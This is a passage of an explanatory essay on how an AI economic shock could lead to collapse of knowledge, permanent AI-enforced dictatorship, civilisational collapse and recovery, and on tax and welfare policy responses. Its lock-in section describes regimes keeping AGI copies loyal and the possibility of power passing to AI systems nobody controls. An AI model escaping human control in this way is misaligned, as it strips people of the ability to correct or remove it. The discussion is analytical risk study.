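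In the model from Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), the best policy also has two phases. A temporary moratorium rebuilds the stock of knowledge, then a permanent cap limits the AI's accuracy. The cap would be hard to defend in practice, since a hospital would have to give today's patients worse advice so that future doctors knew more. Public forums and other ways of sharing what people learn would reduce the danger without making today's advice worse.

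There is little evidence that such a collapse has begun. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release. But programmers who left the site may still have been learning elsewhere.

The model's assumptions are also open to challenge. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) notes that knowledge collapses only if people sharply reduce their own efforts once AI meets their immediate needs. Compulsory training, as in medicine, would limit that reduction. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model has no overlapping generations, so it leaves out older people who could teach the young.

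AI can also add to knowledge, as it has by helping scientists design proteins. In one version of the model, this preserves some general knowledge even if people stop studying. A total loss of knowledge therefore seems unlikely while AI keeps working. It is easier to imagine people understanding less each year even as AI adds to knowledge, which would make them dependent on whoever controlled the AI.

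### How AI could keep a regime in power

The argument that AI could make a political order permanent starts from the reasons past orders ended. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman set it out in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), and the philosopher William MacAskill develops it in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Both papers are from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person.

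| What has changed or ended past regimes | Example | How AGI might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | One state dominates the world, or defence becomes much easier than attack |
| Ageing and death | Soviet policy changed after Stalin died | AI systems that do not age carry out the founder's wishes, or rulers live much longer |
| Coups and revolts | Romania's army turned against Nicolae Ceaușescu in 1989 | Machines that cannot change sides replace soldiers and police |
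| New technologies | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | The regime controls research, or eventually nobody has any major discoveries left to make |
| New generations | Children reject their parents' values | Rulers choose the values of AI systems and perhaps of future children |
| Disasters and mistakes | Droughts and bad plans weaken governments | Better forecasts and large reserves prevent most surprises |

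MacAskill describes how a regime that dominated the world could use AGI to enforce a constitution indefinitely. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, give that AGI power over the police and the army, and store copies in many places. AI systems change as they learn, so the regime would regularly start up an original copy to check that the newer ones still had the right goals.

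Copying makes the stored instructions very durable. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of containing a particular error, and the errors are independent. Most of the copies will contain the error only about once in 3,400 cases if there are three copies, and about once in 100,000 if there are five. A regime could therefore preserve its founder's wishes far more exactly than any religion or dynasty has.

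Keeping the AI loyal to those wishes is harder. Finnveden and his co-authors are less sure that this can be done than they are of the rest of their argument, because people currently know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling other people. But losing the AI's loyalty might not free anyone, since it could leave power with AI systems that nobody controls, which might be just as permanent.

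The regime wouldn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill suggests that rulers who expect to keep power for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and those 20 years to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If a regime has a 10 per cent chance of falling in the first period and that chance halves in each later one, its chance of never falling is about 81 per cent. But if the chance stays at 10 per cent, the regime has only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods and will fall eventually. The argument therefore depends on whether rulers can keep reducing their risk of losing power.

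Finnveden and his co-authors claim only that lock-in would be feasible, not that it is likely. They are most confident about a regime that already dominates the world, which is a very hard condition to meet. Some of the changes in the table would also matter less than they seem. For example, they cite Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if ageing disappeared, since most lose power in other ways.

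Holden Karnofsky used lock-in to argue that this could be the most important century in history, then called lock-in a weak point of his argument in *Weak point in most important century*. *AGI and Lock-in* has since made the case for lock-in much more carefully, but nobody can test it until the technology exists.

### Disorder first, dictatorship afterwards

The sequence in Bales's footnote, in which weak governments fall to coups and strong dictatorships follow, deserves more attention because it shows how collapse could lead to lock-in. Disorder tends to end, but it can give would-be dictators an opportunity they wouldn't have in a healthy society, and AI could then help them stay in power.

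Each step could seem reasonable at the time. After months of blackouts and looting, many people would welcome anyone who could restore order. The new rulers would have good reasons to watch the population closely, especially if AI had made it easier to build biological weapons. MacAskill points out that this surveillance would also protect the rulers. Once they had paid for the cameras and data centres, extending their control would cost little.

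The first half of this sequence has happened many times. Napoleon took power in 1799 after ten years of revolution, and the Taliban took Kabul in 1996 after years of fighting between warlords. Russia went through a slower version after 1991. But disorder doesn't always end this way. Liberia and Sierra Leone held competitive elections after their civil wars, and power has since passed peacefully to the opposition in both countries. Both had help from foreign peacekeepers, who might not be available if many countries broke down at once.

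The second half, in which the dictatorship becomes permanent, has no precedent. Napoleon lost power for good after about 15 years, when foreign armies defeated him. Modern dictators would need working chips, electricity and engineers. If the breakdown destroyed these, the new rulers would have no more control than a medieval king. The most dangerous breakdown would therefore be a moderate one that discredited the government but left the data centres running.

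Humanity might suffer an existential catastrophe after the worst of the disorder was over, if people could never again remove their rulers. Ordinary statistics might not reveal this loss. Electricity would come back, shops would reopen and output might pass its old peak, so the statistics could accurately show an economic recovery.

### Why change might continue

The historical record is strong evidence against permanence. *The vulnerability of aging states*, a study led by Marten Scheffer, found that the risk of a premodern state ending rose for about 200 years and then levelled off. The study covered 324 states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. Even a level risk makes a state almost certain to end eventually. A state with a 0.5 per cent chance of ending each year has about a 61 per cent chance of surviving the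 next century, but less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. Lock-in requires the risk to keep falling, and the study found no such trend.

Rival states are one source of change, because they can invade, shelter exiles or show that life could be better. Finnveden and his co-authors cite Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. But North Korea's rulers have survived for more than 75 years beside a much richer South Korea, through a severe famine and two successions, all without advanced AI. Having rival states does more to prevent a single worldwide regime than to protect people within any one country.

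Competition between countries can also make a breakdown either easier or harder to reverse. With older technology, a government that silenced its scientists and entrepreneurs usually fell behind. If AI did the research, a regime might keep up without giving people any freedom. Competition could even speed up gradual disempowerment.

Citizens would probably stay discontented under any dictatorship that couldn't redesign them. But many regimes have lasted for generations despite discontent, and people usually needed help from soldiers, officials or foreign powers to remove them. Discontent is therefore much more likely to lead to recovery while a regime still relies on people than after machines have replaced them.

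Errors inside regimes are a stronger reason to expect change. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the government took grain from people who were starving. AI could give rulers more accurate information, but only if they wanted to hear it. A dictator who trained AI systems to agree with him would recreate this problem. Copies of one AI also share its blind spots. The calculation about five copies assumed independent errors, but if all five had learned the same mistake, they would all confirm it.

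AI could help reformers too. It could translate banned books, find evidence of corruption in public records and give a small opposition party the legal advice that only governments and large companies can afford today. Reformers gain most while many people can run capable models on their own machines, and least after a regime has taken over the data centres and restricted chip sales.

Continual change also doesn't guarantee eventual freedom. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it can't leave, it will almost certainly enter one in the end. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of entering one within 1,000 years is about 63 per cent. A lasting state could be a good one, such as a democracy that nobody can overthrow but whose voters can still change its laws. The calculation assumes that inescapable states are possible, and we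 can't learn from history whether they are, because no society has yet had the technology to create one.

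## Could an industrial society rebuild after total collapse?

A collapse deep enough to destroy the chip factories would rule out a lasting AI dictatorship for a long time, but the survivors might never rebuild industry. In one scenario, an AI shock ends in war and famine, and industry and central government disappear across most of the world while many people survive. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), a collection of podcast interviews, Toby Ord says that some people put the chance of recovery at 99.9 per cent and others at 10 per cent. He thinks there is very little information to settle the question.

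Writers also rarely say what they mean by recovery. The essay *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* defines it purely by technology, so that a civilisation has recovered when it regains the technology it had just before it became able to cause its own collapse. A slave empire with steelworks and power stations could meet that definition. Most of the research is about whether people would survive and regain such technology, and much less is about whether they would be free.

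### How many people would have to survive?

The most detailed study is Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020). Rodriguez counts civilisation as having collapsed when almost all the world's critical systems, including power, water, industrial farming and effective government, fail together for more than six months. She then asks whether humanity would die out within about a generation:

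| Initial deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90 per cent | 800 million | Major destruction and a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99 per cent | 800,000 | Extensive destruction and a worse nuclear winter | Fairly unlikely |

Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. A smaller group could repopulate the Earth if nothing else went wrong. She puts the minimum for a genetically healthy population at 100 to 1,000 people, and notes that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

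Her optimism depends on a "grace period" of one to ten years, when survivors could live on leftover food and supplies while they learned to farm. Between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers, and she expects more than 50 million of them to have the skills and resources to carry on. But if all the critical systems failed, she expects only several tens of millions of people to survive indefinitely, even in the mildest case, so almost everyone who lived through the initial disaster would die in the collapse that followed.

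Small groups scattered around the world would also be hard to wipe out completely. If 8 million survivors lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of losing them all would be 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. If they lived in 80 groups of 100,000 with the same chance for each, the chance of losing them all would be 45 per cent, though Rodriguez doubts that such large groups would be so likely to die out.

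These figures assume that each group survives or dies out independently of the others. If there were a 10 per cent chance of something that killed every group, such as an engineered disease that spread between them, the risk of extinction would be at least 10 per cent however many groups there were. Rodriguez acknowledges this limitation. Her study also leaves out the possibility of a second catastrophe or centuries of stagnation.

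The population could recover fairly quickly by historical standards. Growing at 1 per cent a year, it would return to its original size in about 240 years after a loss of 90 per cent, and in about 1,200 years after a loss of 99.999 per cent.

### Relearning how to farm and manufacture

Ord is optimistic partly because civilisation arose independently more than five times. People in the Middle East, China and the Americas also domesticated different plants without learning from each other. Survivors would have a big advantage over these early farmers because they would already have wheat, potatoes and cattle. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill puts the chance of recovery at roughly 95 per cent, or 90 per cent if the easily reached coal has run out.

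The Industrial Revolution happened only once, so there is much less evidence that people would repeat it. Other countries copied Britain before they could show whether they would have industrialised alone. The *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future* concede that the Americas were nowhere near industrial technology in 1500, after thousands of years of farming. But survivors would know that engines and electricity were possible and would have broken machines to study. A second study by Rodriguez, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?* (2022), concluded that people could industrialise again, though perhaps much more slowly than the first time. She has since labelled that research outdated.

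These estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if three researchers had reached the same view separately. MacAskill advised Rodriguez on her research, and she contributed to his book. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to restarting civilisation, supervised Rodriguez's research and also contributed to MacAskill's book.

Knowledge would probably survive in some form. Countries with no military alliance with a nuclear power have at least 230,000 libraries, according to What We Owe The Future. Rodriguez looked for skills that would disappear because too few people had them. Even if 99 per cent of people died, many chemists with doctorates would remain, and she expected critical skills to be lost only once deaths reached about 99.99 per cent.

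Small, isolated groups can still forget what their ancestors knew. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and by about 3,500 years ago its people had stopped making bone tools. One explanation is that most pupils end up less skilled than their teacher, so a skill declines unless enough people learn it that a few match or surpass the teacher. Books would slow this kind of loss only if people kept teaching their children to read.

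Farming knowledge is a more urgent problem because what works varies from place to place. In the nineteenth century more than 100 men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for generations, because they didn't know how to hunt there. Modern seed could also cause trouble, because much of today's maize is hybrid, and seed saved from a hybrid crop usually gives a smaller and more uneven harvest the next year. David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after disasters, told 80,000 Hours that losing fertiliser, pesticides, tractors and other industrial inputs would cut food production by about half. He expects civilisation to recover, but says it is "not a sure thing".

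The climate would be worse than the one in which farming began. MacAskill's best guess is that temperatures would stay about the same for 10,000 years after emissions stopped. The main food crops die only when temperatures reach 40 to 50°C, and North America, Europe and China would stay below those limits even with 15 degrees of warming. But crops can fail at much lower temperatures, so this suggests only that people could farm somewhere.

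Continued war might be a bigger obstacle. Ladish (2020), in *Update on civilizational collapse research*, argues that efforts by states would help recovery more than archives would, because individuals lack the necessary resources and infrastructure. A group with a perfect manual for making steel still needs miners, transport and enough food for people who don't farm. It also needs to be confident that a neighbouring warlord won't seize the furnace.

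Salvage would help at first. Ruined cities contain large amounts of refined metal, and melting scrap aluminium takes about a twentieth of the energy needed to make new aluminium from ore. But buildings and machines decay. Modern reinforced concrete starts to deteriorate after about 20 years, so people who spent a century fighting would have much less to salvage than those who made peace quickly.

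### Is there enough coal left?

The first industrial societies began with coal that miners could reach with simple tools. If we have burned most of it, survivors might know how to build a steam engine but have too little fuel to run an industrial economy.

There is still plenty for now. What We Owe The Future gives these figures in exajoules, each of which is roughly the energy in 40 million tonnes of coal:

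| Quantity | Exajoules |
|---|---|
| Fossil fuel energy the world used from 1800 to 1850 | 44 |
| Coal at a single American mine, North Antelope Rochelle in Wyoming | about 24 |
| Fossil fuel energy the world used from 1800 to 1980 | about 7,400 |
| Coal near enough to the surface for open-pit mining, as of 2010 | 7,800 |

The surface coal left in 2010 could have supplied as much energy as the world used from 1800 to 1980. Less than 1 per cent of it would cover the world's energy use from 1800 to 1850.

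Those reserves are shrinking. The world burns about 160 exajoules of coal a year. If two-fifths of it comes from surface mines, people have used about 1,000 exajoules of surface coal since 2010, and at that rate the rest would last about another century. A lack of surface coal would therefore be a minor obstacle to rebuilding after a collapse in the next few decades, but could be a serious one after a collapse in 2150. MacAskill argues that this is another reason to stop burning coal.

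A world total also doesn't show how hard the fuel would be to extract and transport. North Antelope Rochelle is far from any port, and its miners use giant machines that run on diesel and electricity. Survivors with shovels would dig much more slowly, and pits might flood. Oil would be even harder to get. Dartnell thinks people have already taken most of what is easy to reach. Survivors might find some in refinery tanks, but it could have leaked or burned.

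Charcoal can replace coal for making iron, and Brazil already uses it, but it takes a lot of land. Britain made about 2 million tonnes of iron in 1850. If a tonne a year takes 4 hectares of managed woodland, making that much with charcoal would have taken 80,000 square kilometres, more than a third of the island of Great Britain. That was impractical in a crowded country that needed land for food. Land would be less scarce after a collapse because there would be far fewer people, and Dartnell expects forests to grow back over abandoned farms within a decade or two. But land would become scarce again as the population grew.

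For electricity, he suggests windmills that medieval carpenters could have built, driving simple generators made of magnets and copper wire. Argentina and Brazil at first industrialised mainly with hydropower, oil and gas instead of coal. But they could buy machinery from countries that had used coal, while survivors would have nobody to buy from. An industrial recovery without coal therefore seems possible but slow.

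### What would an AI collapse leave behind?

Survivors of an AI collapse would inherit some of the technology that had caused it, but they could not make new advanced chips for a long time, because production depends on a worldwide supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, using parts from thousands of suppliers, and factories in Taiwan produce most of the best chips. A region with a few million people might relearn how to make simple transistors long before it could make a modern processor.

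Existing chips would gradually wear out. If 10 per cent failed each year, 35 per cent would still work after ten years and about 0.5 per cent after fifty, or about 50,000 of an original 10 million. People could make them last longer by storing spares and using them sparingly, so AI could have its own grace period of several decades if people also kept the electricity on.

Stored AI models could be very useful after a collapse. A model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about 4 gigabytes if each parameter takes half a byte. It fits on a memory stick and could run on a good laptop with a solar panel. At the same half byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk, but running it at a useful speed takes a much larger and rarer machine. Survivors could use either model to learn how to purify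 water or to translate a manual, and would get an answer faster than by searching a ruined library.

But AI models make mistakes, and survivors might have no expert who could catch them, especially if doctors and engineers had let their skills fade while AI worked well. Disks and memory sticks also lose data over the years, so someone would have to keep copying the files. A printed book needs no electricity and can last for centuries, so the best use of a surviving model might be to help people write and test practical manuals while the hardware still worked. Ladish's argument suggests, though, that survivors would often lack materials and organisation more than instructions.

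Losing chip factories would also undo the original AI shock, because employers and rulers with few working machines would need people again. The Black Death had a similar effect by making workers scarce, and European wages more than doubled over the next century. A very deep collapse would be terrible, but it might restore people's bargaining power.

If people fully rebuilt industry, they would eventually be able to make advanced AI again. MacAskill gives an example of how one collapse should raise our estimate of the chance of another. Suppose we are 90 per cent confident in a theory that gives civilisation a 1 per cent chance of collapsing in the century after it reaches today's technology, and 10 per cent confident in one that gives it a 40 per cent chance. The overall chance of collapse is then about 5 per cent. If civilisation does collapse, we should have much more confidence in the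 pessimistic theory, and the chance of a second collapse after a full recovery rises to about 33 per cent. MacAskill says that more realistic assumptions would produce a smaller increase.

The calculation leaves out what people might learn from the first collapse. If they kept good records, they might restrict AI before it replaced most workers, or build institutions that could cope with it. But centuries later, people might have only legends about what went wrong. They would also have less coal to rebuild with, and *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* raises the concern that each rebuilding could be harder than the last.

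### Would the rebuilt society be free?

Haydn Belfield thinks extinction and unrecoverable collapse are both unlikely, though nobody can rule them out. He is more concerned that the ethical and political systems that would dominate a recovered world might be much worse than today's. He gave these views in a comment on Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, summarising his chapter "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk" in *How Worlds Collapse*.

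The evidence on survivors, crops and coal doesn't show whether a rebuilt society would be free. Civilisation arose several times, but early states were rarely free. In many farming societies, between 10 and 20 per cent of people were enslaved, according to What We Owe The Future. Even in the early nineteenth century, less than 1 per cent of the world's population lived in a democracy. If survivors repeated this history, they could live with monarchy and slavery for thousands of years before they had elections. MacAskill's figure of 90 or 95 per cent is for regaining civilisation and industry, so the chance of also regaining free institutions must be lower.

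Survivors would also remember better forms of government. They would have constitutions in their libraries, and the oldest among them would have voted. But Denkenberger suggests that a brutal catastrophe might favour people who are less willing to trust strangers, which would make it harder to build any large society, especially one that relies on consent. The first groups to restore order might be armies or religious movements with no interest in elections. If they also controlled the last working computers, they would have a big advantage over their rivals.

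If society rebuilt as a tyranny, the loss would be permanent only if its people could never change it. That seems unlikely without advanced AI, because the rulers would still need soldiers and farmers.

Even so, people can be needed without becoming free. After the Black Death, serfdom faded in much of western Europe, but landlords in much of eastern Europe later tightened it and forced peasants to stay on their estates. Workers were scarce in both regions, but they gained more where lords competed for them, towns offered an escape, and lords lacked the power to stop them leaving.

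## Which economic policies would change the course?

Rebuilding after a total collapse could take centuries, so it matters a great deal what governments do while they can still collect taxes and pay benefits. In an AI shock, they would have to support people who had lost their wages just as revenue from taxing those wages fell. Whether they could afford this would depend mostly on how much the economy grew and how much of the income from capital they could tax.

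### Could governments afford to replace lost wages?

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. The government taxes wages at 30 per cent and capital income at 15 per cent, so it collects 18 + 6 = 24. AI then raises output to 130, but wages fall to 39. At the same tax rates the government collects 25.4, slightly more than before, but its share of output falls from 24 to 19.5 per cent.

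Workers have lost 21 units. To keep its old 24 units for public services and also replace all the lost wages, the government needs 45. The wage tax brings in 11.7, and the other 33.3 has to come from the owners' 91, which takes a capital tax of about 37 per cent. The owners still keep 58 units after tax, compared with 34 before AI arrived. Other assumptions give very different results:

| What happens | Output | Wages | Capital tax needed | What the country's owners keep (34 before) |
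|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output grows by 30 per cent | 130 | 39 | 37% | 58 |
| The same, but an eighth of output goes untaxed to owners abroad | 130 | 39 | 45% | 41 |
| Output grows by only 15 per cent, with the same labour share | 115 | 34.5 | 49% | 41 |
| Output does not grow and wages halve | 100 | 30 | 64% | 25 |

A government can compensate every worker and still leave the owners richer if the economy grows enough. Full compensation without growth makes the owners poorer than before, so they have good reason to fight it. Replacing only take-home pay would cost less. It would require a capital tax of about 30 per cent if output grew by 30 per cent, and 51 per cent if output did not grow. A badly designed tax could discourage investment and so raise the rate needed. If the 37 per cent tax halved growth in this way, the government would need 49 per cent instead.

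The example assumes that public services cost no more than before, which may be too optimistic. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the European Union, where governments tax labour more heavily than capital. Even though AI makes the economy 12 per cent larger in the model, government deficits rise by nearly 1 per cent of output if public services grow in line with what people want, and shrink by 1.5 per cent if governments freeze services instead. The model leaves out any rise in unemployment, so a real AI shock would probably cost governments more.

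Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) estimate in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that an extra half percentage point of productivity growth a year would leave US federal debt lower by 39 per cent of GDP after 30 years. That would offset about half of the officially projected increase. But 30 of the 39 points come from spending growing more slowly than incomes. Congress has usually let much of this spending grow with the economy, so Dynan and colleagues warn that part of the gain may be illusory.

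### Which policy suits which shock?

A policy that works well in a two-year slump can fail if wages never recover, and some policies take years to set up.

| Policy | In a temporary shock | If wages never recover | Must it start beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic unemployment insurance | Works well | Benefits run out | Yes, including the computers that pay it |
| Wage insurance | Works if worse-paid jobs are available | Postpones the loss | Preferably |
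| Retraining | Works if employers are hiring | Fails for most people | Yes, because good courses take time to build |
| Basic income | Helps, but much of the money goes to people who don't need it | Works if it rises with capital income | Only the payment system |
| Shared ownership of capital | Too slow | Works if the shares are large enough | Yes, by many years |
| New taxes on consumption or capital | Less urgent, since governments can borrow | Essential | The tax office needs time to prepare |

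### Insurance and retraining

Unemployment insurance pays people part of their old wage for a limited time after they lose a job. They spend most of it, which limits the fall in demand. *Economic Policy Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) cites studies of the 2008 recession and the pandemic in which longer benefits did little to stop people looking for work. Anthropic has an interest in how governments respond to AI, but academic economists did these studies.

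In the United States, a programme adds weeks of unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high, but it often starts late, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. During the pandemic, many states took months to carry these out on outdated computers. An automatic extension would help even if politicians couldn't agree on whether AI had caused the layoffs. Speed matters because, according to research cited in AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition*, up to 90 per cent of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession.

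An automatic extension of benefits could still fail to start during an AI shock, because it depends on the unemployment rate, which leaves out people who have taken worse jobs or stopped looking. Graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim benefits anyway. If unemployment reaches about 10 per cent, Anthropic suggests monthly payments for new workers who have searched for some time without finding a job.

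Wage insurance covers part of the lost income when people take a new job that pays less. If someone who earned $60,000 takes a job at $40,000, a scheme that covers half the gap pays $10,000 a year, usually for a couple of years. An American study found that this brought enough people back to work to pay for itself, through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue. Canadian and German studies were less encouraging. If AI keeps pushing down pay in the new job, the worker faces the full loss when the payments stop.

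Germany also pays part of workers' lost wages when companies cut hours instead of jobs, and its unemployment barely rose in the 2008 crisis. The policy worked because export orders soon returned. If AI had taken over the work for good, the government would have been paying people to wait for jobs that no longer existed.

Retraining has a mixed record. Solon, a researcher at the Hudson Institute, and Gramm, a former senator, object that past programmes did little for displaced workers, raised costs for everyone else and could leave millions idle. Traditional government courses have often disappointed, but shorter courses linked to particular employers have raised participants' incomes significantly. Economic Security Project's *Shaping Markets* concludes instead from the failure of American aid to workers who lost jobs to imports that help has to match the size of the problem, arrive quickly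 and leave people free to choose. But even good courses depend on employers having jobs to fill, and a two-year course is risky because nobody knows what AI will be able to do by the time it ends.

### Basic income

A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount without conditions. It reaches the people unemployment insurance misses, and nobody has to prove that AI took their job. No country has adopted one permanently, but several have run trials. In Germany, 122 people received €1,200 a month for three years and worked about as many hours as a comparison group. In Texas and Illinois, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that these recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than people who received $50 a month. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), Growiec, Prettner and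 Szkróbka conclude from the wider evidence that such payments generally improve wellbeing and have little effect on how much people work.

These results weaken the objection that people would stop working, but that objection matters less if AI has taken the jobs. The trials can't show how people would live through decades without work. They also can't show the effects of the taxes needed to pay everyone, because the participants' neighbours did not have to fund the payments.

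In the example economy with an output of 130, a basic income worth a tenth of output would cost 13 units and need a capital tax of about 28 per cent. That rate is well below the 37 per cent needed to replace all lost wages, but the money would also go to people who have lost nothing. A laid-off manager with a $600,000 mortgage would receive the same as a neighbour who had kept his job. A basic income would therefore do more to prevent hunger than to prevent a mortgage crisis.

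The payment also has to grow. If it starts at 10 per cent of output and stays fixed while the economy grows by 5 per cent a year, it is worth less than 4 per cent of output after 20 years. Growiec and colleagues would link the payment to income from capital, but they expect the owners of capital to lobby against that.

### Sharing the ownership of AI

Governments could also give people part of the capital itself. A sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, could buy shares in AI companies. Under universal basic capital, each person would hold such shares directly. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a proposal by Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz for governments to collect a tax in shares instead of money.

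In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) see shared ownership as insurance. The shares are likely to pay most if AI replaces workers, which is when people would need the money. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little, but people still have their wages. The insurance fails if competition passes most of the gains to AI's users rather than its shareholders.

The main difficulty is scale. The United States government has begun to open investment accounts for newborn children, with $1,000 in each. At 5 per cent a year after inflation, $1,000 grows to about $2,400 in 18 years, far too little to replace a wage. Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, and paying out 3 per cent of it a year would give each citizen about $9,000. A fund with $300,000 for every American would cost about $100 trillion, more than all the country's listed companies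 are worth.

Shared ownership therefore has to begin long before people need it. Anthropic wants the government to extend the accounts to young adults and workers in exposed occupations now, but accepts that the accounts wouldn't help with losses that come soon. Anthropic would also let people withdraw money for retraining or moving house. Growiec and colleagues argue that people should not be able to sell their shares at all, because ownership would otherwise become concentrated again. Withdrawals make sense if the shock is temporary, but someone who spends the account on a course has nothing left if wages never recover.

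### Taxes on wages, consumption and capital

Raising taxes on wages can't solve the problem if there are few wages to tax. Korinek and Lockwood derive a limit. If owners of capital receive a share *α* of output and *ε* measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their pay, a wage tax can raise at most

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

as a share of output. With *ε* = 0.5, the limit is 46 per cent of output when capital receives 40 per cent, but only 26 per cent when capital receives 70 per cent and about 5 per cent when it receives 95 per cent.

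Korinek and Lockwood would rely on consumption taxes first. In their model, a constant 25 per cent tax on everything people buy has the same effect as a 20 per cent tax on wages plus a one-off 20 per cent levy on existing wealth. Owners of wealth pay the consumption tax when they spend, and it doesn't make investing less attractive. But it falls heavily on poor people unless the government returns much of the revenue to them. They would make capital taxes the main source of revenue only if AI systems controlled most capital and used much of the output for their own purposes. In the researchers' simplest model, the best tax would then take about 4 per cent of that capital each year.

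They object to taxing capital sooner because it slows useful growth. Suppose investors need a return of at least 8 per cent to build a data centre. A 37 per cent tax would reduce a 20 per cent return to 12.6 per cent, which is still enough, but it would reduce a 10 per cent return to 6.3 per cent, and that project wouldn't be built. A tax only on returns above 8 per cent would stop neither project. But tax officials can't observe the minimum return investors need, and a high return may be the reward for a risk that paid off.

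Capital can also move abroad, so Growiec and colleagues think capital taxes would often need international cooperation. Land can't move, but natural resources provide less than 5 per cent of income, which limits what a land tax could raise. A government could also base a company's contribution on its sales in the country instead of where its offices are. Rich people seem to move less than many fear. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) uses research which found that each percentage point of wealth tax reduces the number of very wealthy residents by about 2 per cent. Wealthy people also avoid the tax without moving, by declaring less wealth.

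Several American proposals would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process and companies charge for. Tokens are a poor unit to tax because AI companies decide how to divide text into them and could change the count to pay less. Token prices are also falling so fast that a fixed tax per token could soon exceed the price. Growiec and colleagues expect most income in the long run to go to the owners of chips and robots rather than software, because AI software is easy to copy.

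Korinek and Lockwood would accept a token tax on consumers but would exempt businesses, so that the tax doesn't distort production. That exemption would cover companies that replace their staff with AI, so the tax would do nothing to slow layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas instead propose a tax on each automated task, to make companies automate less. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds another reason to tax AI: it becomes worthwhile once people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual work. A government therefore has to decide whether it mainly wants revenue or a slower transition. For revenue, a broad tax on consumption or profits looks better than a token tax.

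Taxing AI companies' profits may also raise too little at first to compensate displaced workers. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an AI monopoly whose early profits grow more slowly than displaced workers' losses. The government would first have to tax well-paid workers who benefit from AI, such as software architects. Later, as AI improved, a profit tax alone could keep displaced workers at their old standard of living.

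### Countries without AI companies

Countries that import AI have a harder problem because much of the profit goes abroad. Wossnig models a country like Britain that pays American or Chinese companies about an eighth of its output in AI licence fees. Taxes on company profits, robots and computing mostly miss this money. A tax on AI companies' local sales would reach it, as would a tax that customers deduct from payments abroad. Such taxes can provoke retaliation. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. In Wossnig's model, foreigners eventually own about 70 per cent of the country's capital. The figure depends heavily on his assumptions, but it shows how a shortage of tax revenue could become a lasting loss of economic control.

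A poorer country could also lose jobs to AI that nobody there uses. In the Philippines, roughly 1.8 million people do call centre and other office work for foreign clients. If an American bank replaces its call centre in Manila with AI in Virginia, the Philippines loses wages, tax revenue and foreign currency, while the bank books the savings in the United States. The Philippine government can't tax those savings, even with a levy on imported AI, because nobody has sold any AI in the Philippines.

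At home, much depends on whether AI replaces workers or helps them. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models a Latin American economy in which imported AI becomes cheaper. If it replaces workers in formal jobs, more people turn to informal work such as street trading, where they usually pay no income tax and have no unemployment insurance. If it makes formal workers more productive, formal employment grows. Estimates from 2024 suggest that generative AI could affect 26 to 38 per cent of the region's jobs but could automate only 2 to 5 per cent, though AI has improved a great deal since then.

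Informal work could help families through a temporary shock, much as garden plots did in Russia, but it would not pay for hospitals. Only 52 per cent of the world's people have any form of social protection, according to figures Anthropic cites. In 2020, Togo sent money to informal workers' phones within weeks of its first pandemic restrictions. Governments can build simple payment systems quickly, but they still need money to send. Growiec and colleagues think a basic income would have to be global if AI could do all work, but no existing institution could collect the taxes for it.

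### What governments and companies had done by late 2026

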